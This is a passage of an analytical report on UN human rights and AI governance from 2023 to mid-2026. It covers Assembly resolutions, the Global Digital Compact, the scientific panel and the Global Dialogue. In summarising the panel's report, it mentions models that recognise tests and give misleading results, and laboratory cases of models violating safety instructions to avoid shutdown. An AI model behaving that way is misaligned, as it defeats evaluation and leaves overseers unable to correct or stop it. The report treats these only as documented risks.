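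Paragraph 6 is a list of 17 measures, which the Assembly only "encourages". Several would be familiar to an AI safety engineer:

- Developers should test for risks and reduce them before they deploy a system.
- Users and outsiders should be able to report flaws, misuse and incidents after deployment.
- Labels or watermarks should help people recognise AI-generated content, where this is technically feasible.
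- People affected by automated decisions should get notice and an explanation, with human review, a human alternative or effective redress where appropriate.

The last of these is more useful than the Council's 2023 wording because it gives some idea of what explainability is for. A person needs to know that a machine took part in a decision before she can ask someone to review it.

In paragraph 9, the Assembly encouraged the private sector to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The text does not mention human rights due diligence by name, although the Assembly had called for it three months earlier. The nearest equivalents in the text are "risk and impact assessments", which are narrower.

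### Praise and objections from civil society

Nine civil society organisations, including Access Now, ECNL, Global Partners Digital and Privacy International, responded to the American text in a joint statement, *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, which Article 19 published. They strongly commended the call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and recalled that getting such messages across had been "an uphill battle". They recommended the Assembly's December resolution, 78/213, as a starting point for further work, but did not mention that it contained nearly the same call. They called the list of safeguards a "useful menu of options" for states and companies. As a next step, they wanted a ban on particular technologies, such as software said to detect people's emotions or gender.

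One of the groups' five objections was about money. They complained that the Assembly had answered the digital divide with "stronger partnerships" and no firm commitments. This is slightly unfair, because the Assembly did call for more research funding and for financing to developing countries, though it gave no sums, dates or donors.

Their objection to the civilian limit was the most serious. The signatories argued that blanket exemptions for the military or national security are inconsistent with international law, and that safety and trustworthiness matter at least as much in military AI as in civilian AI. They added that no standard exists for separating the two when a system has both uses. An image recognition model that finds people after an earthquake can also find targets, and the Assembly did not say which rules apply to its developer. The groups feared that governments would use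 the distinction to exempt police and border agencies as well, and pointed to the gaps for law enforcement, migration control and national security in the European Union's AI Act. The major military powers would probably not have let the text through without the limit, but that does not answer the legal objection.

The groups also found too little room for civil society and marginalised communities in decisions about AI. They accused the Assembly of "techno-solutionism", meaning reliance on technology to reach goals that governments were failing to reach for lack of political will, and gave climate change as an example. They regretted that the Assembly had tied AI to the social, economic and environmental parts of the development agenda and said much less about human rights. In contrast, the US government's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2024) said that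 the Assembly had made human rights central to the development and use of AI. The resolution's text gives more support to the critics, as only one of its 13 operative paragraphs is mainly about human rights, although its definition of trustworthy AI includes respect for them.

The signatory groups also objected to the procedure. The United States had taken its draft straight to the full Assembly, without the usual committee stage, and the groups asked sponsors not to repeat this "solo approach". China took the same route a few months later. The groups also urged states to develop an AI resolution within the UN's human rights system, to complement the Assembly's text on development. Two and a half years later, the Human Rights Council adopted one.

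### Resolution 78/311: the Chinese text

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* on 1 July 2024. "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping a country acquire the skills, institutions and equipment it needs. The Assembly wrote that all member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. It encouraged states, especially developed ones, to offer training, technical assistance, joint research and technology transfer, and suggested voluntary international laboratories and capacity-building centres. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

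The Assembly again limited itself to civilian AI, this time in a plain sentence that the resolution "does not touch" military development or use. Other passages come from the American text with parts missing, and the omissions mostly concern human rights:

- The American text describes trustworthy AI as "privacy preserving". The Chinese text has a similar description without those words, and privacy comes up nowhere else in it.
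- In March the Assembly listed the harms that badly designed or misused AI could do, including to human rights. In July it wrote only of "potential risks and challenges".
- The Chinese text does not include the call to stop using certain AI systems, or anything on impact assessments, human oversight, remedies or the Guiding Principles.

The remaining human rights provisions are mostly general. States should build up AI "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", and human rights "must be respected" in international cooperation. The only specific provision is a request for "proactive measures" against racism, discrimination and other forms of algorithmic bias.

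In the preamble of China's resolution, the Assembly "reaffirmed" both resolution 78/213 and resolution 78/265. Its sponsors therefore upheld the call they had not repeated, and the omissions should not be read as a retreat from the earlier texts. A narrower resolution can also leave things out because another one covers them. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said that the two texts were complementary and that the American one was "more general" (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). Still, a government could now quote the UN on AI without quoting it on privacy or remedies.

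The Chinese text is stronger than the American one in one respect. In March the Assembly had recognised a need for more collaboration to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", whereas in July it called upon the international community to provide one. At the same press briefing, Fu made clear what he had in mind by attacking a US Treasury proposal, then ten days old, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

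### Why neither text went to a vote

The American draft focused on safety and trust, while China's focused on access and capacity. Only a few states, such as Liberia and Sierra Leone, were among the first sponsors of both. The 55 states sponsoring the American draft of 11 March included Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Western Europe, along with many African and Latin American countries. The first sponsors of China's draft included Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Pakistan, but no Western country, according to the copy in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024).

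By the time the resolutions were adopted, the groups of sponsors had largely merged. China signed on to the American text at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The United States then co-sponsored the Chinese text, which ended up with more than 140 sponsors.

One reason is that each side put the other's main concern into its own text. The operative parts of both resolutions begin with an identically worded resolve to bridge the digital divides. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the United States took comments from 120 countries, and that developing countries obtained wording on threats to jobs and on basic infrastructure such as electricity and broadband. The adopted text is vaguer on infrastructure, mentioning only "digital infrastructure connectivity". China in turn adopted the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy"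 and included respect for intellectual property, which matters to the countries whose companies own most of the technology.

The Americans also accepted changes to the wording. A senior official told reporters that they spent more than 40 hours in negotiating sessions and had "lots of heated conversations", including with Russia and China. According to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024), the official said of Russia, China and Cuba, "We did generally include most of their suggested edits." The official did not say which edits, but the line about a non-discriminatory business environment may well have been one, since China emphasized it so much afterwards.

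States gave up very little by agreeing to the two resolutions. Neither is binding, and neither covers military AI. Under the American text, states are to promote safeguards "where appropriate" and in line with their "national priorities and circumstances". China could accept these safeguards while preparing rules that would require generative AI to "adhere to the core socialist values", as Data Center Knowledge noted. Under the Chinese text, technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so companies can refuse to share their technology. The Secretary-General was to write his report within existing resources.

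None of this fully explains why governments accepted the call to stop using some AI systems, the part of either text that a state relying on mass surveillance would find hardest to accept. It probably helped that the Assembly had already agreed to the same sentence in December, since a state that objected in March would have had to explain what had changed. The setting may have mattered too. China and India both dissociated themselves from the Council's resolution 53/29 in July 2023, although it contained no such call. Eight months later, India was among the countries named in EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which the sponsors of the American text issued a week before its adoption. The text in Geneva had been almost entirely about human rights, while the one in New York also included promises on development that both governments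 wanted, which made it easier to accept.

The agreement did not last in the same form. The second Trump administration seems to have abandoned the approach to international institutions that produced the American text, while China's position has stayed broadly the same, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

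### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* at a summit in New York in September 2024, as an annex to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. The Compact isn't a treaty, but its language is more direct than that of an ordinary resolution, because the governments wrote "we commit" rather than calling on one another to act. The third of its five objectives concerns human rights online, and the fifth concerns the governance of AI. Like the American and Chinese texts, it covers only the non-military domain.

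Under the third objective, governments committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with human rights law, preventing and addressing harm through safeguards that include due diligence, oversight and remedies, and refraining from internet shutdowns. They called on technology companies to carry out due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life cycle, and to give people access to effective remedies in line with the Guiding Principles. This restores the explicit mention of due diligence, which the Assembly had not referred to by name in March.

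The civil society statement had urged states to bring the call to stop using unlawful AI into the negotiations on the Compact, but the call is not in the final text. The closest provision is a promise to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems in compliance with international law, which covers how governments run a system but not whether they should run it at all.

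*Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, published by Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a political foundation, says the Compact became vaguer with each revision as diplomats looked for consensus. Civil society groups particularly regretted that it omitted the principles of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality in relation to mass surveillance. The Compact is indeed less specific on surveillance than resolution 78/213, in which the Assembly called on states in December 2023 to use targeted surveillance technology only in line with legality, necessity and proportionality. In the Compact, governments promised only that their laws on surveillance and encryption would comply with international law. They did use the word "proportionate", but for the handling of data in general.

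Negotiators also reduced the role of OHCHR, according to the foundation. The human rights office had begun advising governments and others on human rights and technology. In the Compact, governments "acknowledge" these efforts but specify that OHCHR should give the advice upon request, within its existing mandate and with voluntary resources. OHCHR could continue the work if it found donors, but this was little help to an office already short of money.

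Under the Compact's fifth objective, governments committed to setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly created both in 2025. The panel, with members from all regions, was to use evidence to assess the impact, risks and opportunities of AI. The dialogue was to bring governments and others together alongside existing UN meetings. One diplomat from a developed country and one from a developing country would lead the talks on how the two bodies would work. The Compact requires governments to respect human rights law whenever they use AI or manage its risks, but it gives neither body a specific task on human rights.

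## 2025 to mid-2026: the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, UN member states had promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details to later talks. Spain and Costa Rica led those talks, which produced the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Only one of its 12 operative paragraphs mentions human rights.

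### What the Assembly created

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesize and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly did not ask them to run experiments and gave them no right to inspect companies' models. They must issue an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add thematic briefs. The panel may therefore report how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people, but not tell governments to ban it. The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue. The panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, also update the Assembly up to twice a year.

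The UN Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. He must give "due consideration" to government nominees but can pass over them, though this may cause some diplomatic friction. At most two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

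Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so during their term. The Assembly did not say what should happen after a disclosure, and its resolution does not disqualify candidates who have a conflict of interest or require the UN to publish the disclosures.

Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The third revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June 2025 draft, applied this limit to "this resolution". The final text extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". Under the June wording, the panel might have argued that it could study a military system if its scientific work required it. The final wording rules that out, but it leaves open how to treat systems with both civilian and military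 uses, which civil society groups had complained about in 2024.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York alongside an existing UN conference. It is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", such as companies, researchers and civil society. Participants are to discuss international cooperation and share best practices, and the two co-chairs, both ambassadors, then write a summary. The resolution that set up the Dialogue provides for no declaration, decision or vote.

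In a more ambitious provision, the UN General Assembly decided that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, would consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. Until then, the UN has to support both from existing resources and voluntary donations.

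Secondary accounts often make the two bodies sound more powerful or more specialized than they are. The UN's *FAQ* describes the Dialogue as "the space to act" on the panel's science, but also states that it is not a negotiating forum. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) calls the panel a safety body in its headline, although the Assembly asked it to assess opportunities as well as risks.

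### Human rights in the resolution

In paragraph 4, the UN General Assembly listed seven topics for the Dialogue. The fifth is "respect for and protection and promotion of human rights" in the field of AI. The sixth, on transparency, accountability and human oversight "in a manner that complies with international law", partly overlaps with the fifth but does not mention human rights. The list follows a statement that the discussions are meant to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides.

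The resolution contains nothing else on human rights. The Assembly gave the panel no task specifically on human rights, although the word "impacts" is broad enough to include them, and did not require any member to have expertise in them. The resolution does not mention the Human Rights Council, OHCHR, the two covenants, the UN Guiding Principles or human rights due diligence. Its preamble recalls resolutions 78/213 and 78/265 only by number, so it does not repeat the Assembly's earlier call to stop using certain AI systems.

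The practical effect was on institutions, since OHCHR had no guaranteed role in the scientific panel or the Global Dialogue and depended on their organizers for an invitation. States' obligations under the treaties they have ratified remain the same.

### The vote on the panel's members

More than 2,600 people applied or were put forward for the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40, including two each from the United States, China and Germany.

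The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN press account of the meeting. She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

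The objection doesn't quite fit the panel, which can't regulate anything. Her government had also let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote six months earlier. She urged the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" and named human rights as one of them. By that argument, the Human Rights Council would be a more legitimate place to discuss AI than the new bodies, at least where AI affects people's rights.

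Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this created a potential conflict of interest. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such links but does not exclude anyone who has them. The UN account includes no reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

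The supporters wanted different things from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked that developing countries be fairly included in shaping AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules, which the Assembly had not required.

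### The preliminary report

The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as its co-chairs. It released its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote, and plans a comprehensive one for 2027, according to the UN (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the report as a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in every detail.

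Its central finding is an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may get it too late to act. The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months, while methods for testing the systems lagged behind. Developers design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly get the data that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise a test and produce misleading results. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, will follow instructions. It cited laboratory cases in which models violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

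The panel also documented how few countries and companies control the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

The panel was much less sure on other questions, including employment. Among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel drew no firm conclusion from this, which seems right.

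Human rights share one of the report's seven domains with information and democracy, and also come up in a separate passage on children. Several of the panel's concerns, including data collection, surveillance and bias, resemble those OHCHR raised in 2021. The panel also warned that when nobody can explain an AI-supported decision, courts have trouble deciding who is liable and victims have trouble getting a remedy.

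The newer material is mostly about generative AI. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualized deepfakes. Between July 2023 and July 2024, researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries, many of which held elections in or near that period. In one laboratory study, a model optimized for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. That result is a poor guide to how many votes a real campaign could change, because voters outside a study hear from both sides and can ignore a chatbot. The panel linked these developments to the rights to privacy, freedom of thought, free expression and political participation in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

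Two of the Scientific Panel's findings bear on the safeguards in earlier UN resolutions. The first is about human oversight, which the Human Rights Council had listed among its safeguards in 2023. The Panel reported that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve outcomes. It suggested assigning people to decisions that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgment, and noted that oversight is not yet a measurable requirement. A government could therefore satisfy the usual UN wording by having an official approve every automated decision, even if this protected nobody.

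The other is about human rights due diligence and impact assessments, which the panel called "established tools" for finding and reducing AI risks. Its main evidence was an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations had guided the regulators. The analysis is a reasonable basis for designing an impact assessment, but it does not show that companies that carry out assessments do less harm. The panel acknowledged that the evidence on whether governance instruments work in practice is thin.

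*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because these would politicize the panel's work. The panel's report still makes some in effect. It calls a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required", and it states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. But its chapters on human rights do not name any application that governments should ban.

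Guterres, who had no such limits on what he could recommend, told governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

### The first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the ITU's annual AI summit. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The UN describes the Dialogue as bringing together all 193 member states, but it counted delegations from 163 countries. It also counted more than 3,000 participants, including six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

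Organizations and individuals had sent in 1,532 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the top priority. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The organizers condensed the Assembly's seven topics into four clusters. Three covered the opportunities and implications of AI, unequal access to it, and its safety. The fourth combined human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. OHCHR was not part of the Dialogue's joint secretariat, but it prepared the session on the fourth cluster with the World Bank, a role that resolution 79/325 had not given it.

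Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the session by comparing AI with medicines, which undergo 10 to 15 years of trials and review before reaching the market. He argued that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety standards, so regulation need not hold back innovation. The comparison suits a diagnostic tool better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Türk was more precise about human oversight, saying that a named person should have the authority, competence, time and independence to change what a system does or stop it, according to the transcript in the UN's *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. That gives governments something they could check, which the Council's 2023 wording did not.

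Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, said at the same session that almost one in four of the women activists, human rights defenders and journalists her agency surveyed had experienced online violence involving AI. She wanted mandatory safeguards before deployment and responsibility for everyone from the developer of a model to the company that builds it into a product. Morocco's minister said that most regulation deals with external harm, but people manipulated by an algorithm may not notice, and the effect is hard to measure. David Kaye had faced a similar difficulty in 2018 with the right to hold an opinion.

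Some speakers raised military AI even though the Dialogue was limited to civilian AI. Türk warned about automated decisions in military systems, and in his opening speech Guterres called for controls on "killer robots", according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The limit made it unlikely that the Dialogue would act on these concerns.

The main product was the co-chairs' summary, which observed four areas of "emerging convergence". The third, as quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was that human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harm, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This is weaker than the text the Assembly adopted in 2024, which called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. A government can consider human rights and still use such a system.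 The summary also has less standing than a resolution, since the UN describes these points as the co-chairs' own observations.

Guterres also announced an AI Child Safety Pledge and a network for cooperation on capacity-building, and pressed for a global fund for AI. The UN collected more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments and others on a website, all voluntary.

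### Objections from several sides

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, argue that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They point out that researchers and affected communities documented many of the harms years ago, so another place to discuss them does little for the people harmed. They also found that speakers seldom named the companies and governments responsible and said little about domestic surveillance. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need discussion from well-documented harms, and to set out mandatory disclosures and red lines based on those harms.

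The UN says it left out negotiation on purpose so that every country could take part on an equal footing. This defence has some merit, because small delegations are at a disadvantage when negotiators argue over wording late into the night. But without negotiation, a government also risks very little by attending. The consultations planned for 2027 may show whether states will agree to anything more specific.

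Five civil society coalitions made more detailed demands in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found the discussion of human rights uneven across the clusters and wanted the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks. Their examples included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that enable lethal force, though the last is hard to fit within a civilian mandate. They said the Assembly's 2024 resolution had explicitly called for such prohibitions. The resolution came close to doing so but named no applications. The four areas of convergence include none of the prohibitions the coalitions wanted.

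The coalitions also asked for more money for OHCHR and the Council's experts, and suggested that governments account for their use of AI in the Universal Periodic Review, the Council's regular examination of each state's human rights record. The review proposal, unlike a ban, would not require a new agreement on which systems are unacceptable, and any state can already raise AI when it questions another during a review.

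The United States took a limited part in the Dialogue. Aneja and Gupta write of its absence, but Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Sending an adviser is consistent with the US objection in February, because it let the government put its view on record without treating the Dialogue as a place where governments settle policy.

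Many developing countries had the opposite complaint, that they had too little influence over AI and too little access to it. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, said that many states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Spain's digital minister warned that without action the global South would be little more than a battery and a source of data for the great powers. Linda Bonyo, who founded the African organisation Lawyers Hub and co-chaired the human rights session with the Spanish minister, said some participants had struggled to get visas to attend.

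Aneja and Gupta also question part of this agenda, the assumption that more access to AI is always good. They think it hides the question of who profits when a poor country adopts an unreliable technology. Their warning is fair for some projects, but it doesn't address the position of governments that want the ability to test and adapt foreign systems themselves. The Scientific Panel had treated that ability as part of the AI divide.

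China offered these governments an alternative. At a conference in Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the organization offered more symbolism than clear commitments.

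## 2024 to mid-2026: the steps in Geneva towards a resolution on AI

In February 2024, while governments in New York were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact, the President of the Human Rights Council asked the ambassadors of The Gambia, Luxembourg and South Korea to lead discussions on AI and the digital divide. The Council had already written about AI in resolutions on broader subjects, and the ambassadors were to consider, among other things, what more it needed to do.

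### The President's discussions

In April the ambassadors, as co-facilitators, gave the President a "non-paper", an informal document for discussion. In it, they asked how the Council could promote an approach to AI based on human rights and "help avoid a further deepening of the digital divide" (UN Human Rights Council co-facilitators, 2024). They treated lack of access to AI as a human rights problem in itself, because it can widen existing inequalities in education, work and social security.

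The ambassadors listed possible benefits, such as faster diagnosis of disease and navigation tools for people with impaired vision, and risks ranging from biased hiring to autonomous weapons. They also raised the risk that AI that does not share human goals might escape control and threaten the right to life, a subject far from the Council's usual work.

They gave the Council 11 options. The easiest was to keep adopting resolutions and requesting reports. The Council could also write authoritative guidance on how existing rights apply to AI, ask states about AI in the Universal Periodic Review, or appoint new experts on data and AI. It could even recommend to the General Assembly how international law should develop, which might eventually lead to a treaty.

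By July the co-facilitators had reduced these to eight draft recommendations, which they presented at a meeting in Geneva (UN Human Rights Council co-facilitators, *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide*, 2024). The most ambitious was for a task force with members from every region, which would bring the Council's scattered work on technology into one framework and monitor how AI develops. They proposed only to "explore the opportunity" of appointing a special rapporteur on AI and new technologies.

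A year later, when the Council next adopted a resolution on digital technologies, it gave coordination to OHCHR rather than creating a task force or special rapporteur, although South Korea led both efforts. Covering AI in the Universal Periodic Review also remained a proposal, and civil society coalitions were still asking for it in July 2026. The discussions probably did more to get delegations used to AI as a subject in its own right than to change how the Council works.

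### OHCHR's mapping report

In resolution 53/29, the Council had asked OHCHR to map the UN's human rights work on digital technology. Scott Campbell, a senior OHCHR official, presented the mapping report in early July 2024. It covers the work of the Council, OHCHR, the treaty bodies and the special procedures. The Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024) states that the main gaps were in carrying out existing obligations, not in the obligations themselves.

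South Korea's ambassador, Yun Seong-deok, later described the remaining problems as poor coordination, overlaps, contradictions and insufficient implementation. The Council's two resolutions of 2023, for example, describe unacceptable AI in different words, and an official deciding whether to buy a facial recognition system would find no clear answer in either.

If the mapping report is right, clear guidance on the existing rules and a way to get states to follow them would help more than another list of principles. The Council took up the need for guidance in 2025.

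### Resolution 59/11

The Council adopted its fourth resolution on new and emerging digital technologies, 59/11, without a vote on 7 July 2025. South Korea led the core group, which was still the six states that had begun the series in 2019. More than 60 countries co-sponsored the text, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025).

The main provision on AI is paragraph 4 of the Spanish draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Las tecnologías digitales nuevas y emergentes y los derechos humanos* (2025). The Council called upon states and, where applicable, others to stop using AI applications that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to rights, until adequate safeguards are in place. The General Assembly had made the same request in resolution 78/213 in December 2023. Czechia had led that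 resolution, and its delegate welcomed the repetition of the request.

The Council had therefore accepted most of the recommendation that Global Partners Digital had found missing from resolution 53/29, which was to halt or ban AI that is incompatible with human rights law. The organisation had wanted the recommendation to cover the spread of such systems as well as their use. Like the Assembly, the Council mentioned only use and did not define an undue risk.

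In paragraph 5, the Council encouraged technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, voluntary joint laboratories and centres for capacity-building in AI, closely following China's General Assembly resolution of July 2024. Delegates in Geneva had thus combined the strictest human rights request from one Assembly text with the development provisions of another. The Americans and Chinese had similarly drawn on each other's concerns in New York.

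That may be one reason why China joined the consensus, after abstaining in 2021 and dissociating itself in 2023. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025), the Chinese delegate still objected to unspecified wording that states had not agreed on, and said that the paragraph on a planned meeting did not properly reflect the Council's rules on the participation of non-governmental organisations. India, which had also dissociated itself in 2023, no longer had a seat on the Council, so the smoother adoption is only partly a sign of wider agreement.

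Other speakers mostly praised the text. Brazil wanted the UN to be the place where governments discuss regulation. Chile welcomed the attention to technology-facilitated violence against women. Germany and Czechia liked the emphasis on coordination and avoiding duplicate work, given the UN's shortage of money.

In the preamble, the Council stressed that the new scientific panel and Global Dialogue should be based on human rights law in both their mandates and their operations. The request had little success with the General Assembly, which created them seven weeks later with a resolution that mentions human rights in a single operative paragraph.

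The Council also asked OHCHR to hold regular online meetings of UN bodies that work on digital technology, and to write a study of states' obligations and companies' responsibilities over the whole life cycle of new technologies. OHCHR was then to bring governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society together before the Council's sixty-fourth session to discuss the study and how to put it into practice. The whole programme would cost the UN $107,200.

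### Governments and companies that buy AI

At the same session, the Council received *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights about organisations that use AI but do not build it, which include most governments and companies. The report draws on more than 75 written submissions and on consultations in several regions.

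A government has its best opportunity to prevent harm from an AI system before buying it, when it can still ask questions, set conditions or decline to buy. The Working Group found that governments often waste this opportunity. A few large companies design most AI, so a ministry may have little choice of supplier and find it hard to switch later. Its procurement staff often know less than the seller about how the product works, have little time to test the seller's claims, and may know even less about human rights law.

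Chile has tried to correct this with standard tender documents that ask suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, analyses of bias and extra data protection. The Netherlands set up a public register of government algorithms in 2022, after the failure of the welfare fraud system that OHCHR had criticised. But the Working Group found that governments tend to disclose their use of AI in low-risk areas but little or nothing about its use in defence and intelligence. The European Union's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from publishing their use of high-risk systems in its public database.

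Mistakes in public services can be especially serious because people usually cannot switch to another provider. In Nigeria, an automated scheme for cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic may have excluded poor people because it used criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account. The Working Group also received reports that China was using facial recognition to identify dissenters and ethnic minorities, and that AI was being used to identify human rights defenders in India and the Philippines. A better contract would not have prevented the harm in these three countries, which seems to have been intentional.

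A company that buys AI remains responsible for how it uses the product. When Spain's data protection authority fined the country's football league over biometric identification in stadiums, the league tried to avoid this responsibility by arguing that it did not process the data itself. Small buyers have a more reasonable excuse, since they lack the staff to examine a model and the power to make its developer change it. The Working Group advised them to act together, because many companies in an industry buy from the same developers. It also warned that companies using AI to screen suppliers for abuses cannot leave their own due diligence to software.

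Victims often have no remedy because they do not know that a machine was used in the decision. Even if they find out, they may be unable to prove what it did. The Working Group suggested moving the burden of proof to the company or authority, and giving transparency priority over trade secrets where the risk to human rights is high. This would help victims more than a general right to complain, because whoever holds the evidence would have to produce it.

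The Working Group wrote that current legislation "does not set absolute limits" on AI. This is hard to reconcile with its own statement that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems, though it rightly pointed out that companies may still export them. According to the Geneva Centre's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), the group's chair told the Council that development and deployment are closely connected, even though the report covers only deployment.

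### Freedom of expression and disinformation

Irene Khan, who holds the post David Kaye held in 2018, presented her final report as special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression on 17 June 2026. She warned the Council about the rapid expansion of AI, digital surveillance and the growing concentration of power, according to Dolgoff (2026) of the Geneva International Centre for Justice. The title of her report refers to governing "the digital sphere", which is broader than Kaye's main subject of how platforms rank, remove and target content.

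On 6 July the Council adopted a resolution on freedom of opinion and expression that Canada and a core group had presented. It stressed that nobody should develop or use AI applications that cannot operate consistently with human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*. Adding development goes beyond resolution 59/11 because it covers a company that builds an unlawful surveillance system solely for foreign customers and might never use it.

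The Council also urged AI developers and platforms to carry out human rights due diligence and to be more open about automated decisions. It named profiling, facial recognition, voice cloning and deepfakes among the dangers. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom organisation, wrote that the Council had given significant attention to AI and other new technologies, although the resolution also covers many other subjects, including the imprisonment of journalists and internet shutdowns.

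A resolution on disinformation from the same session contains a third version of the call. The draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026), asks states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate lawfully or that pose undue risks. The call does not cover developing such systems, and it omits the "unless and until" clause of resolution 59/11. The draft also encourages states to develop watermarks, labels and other ways to trace AI-generated content, where technically feasible.

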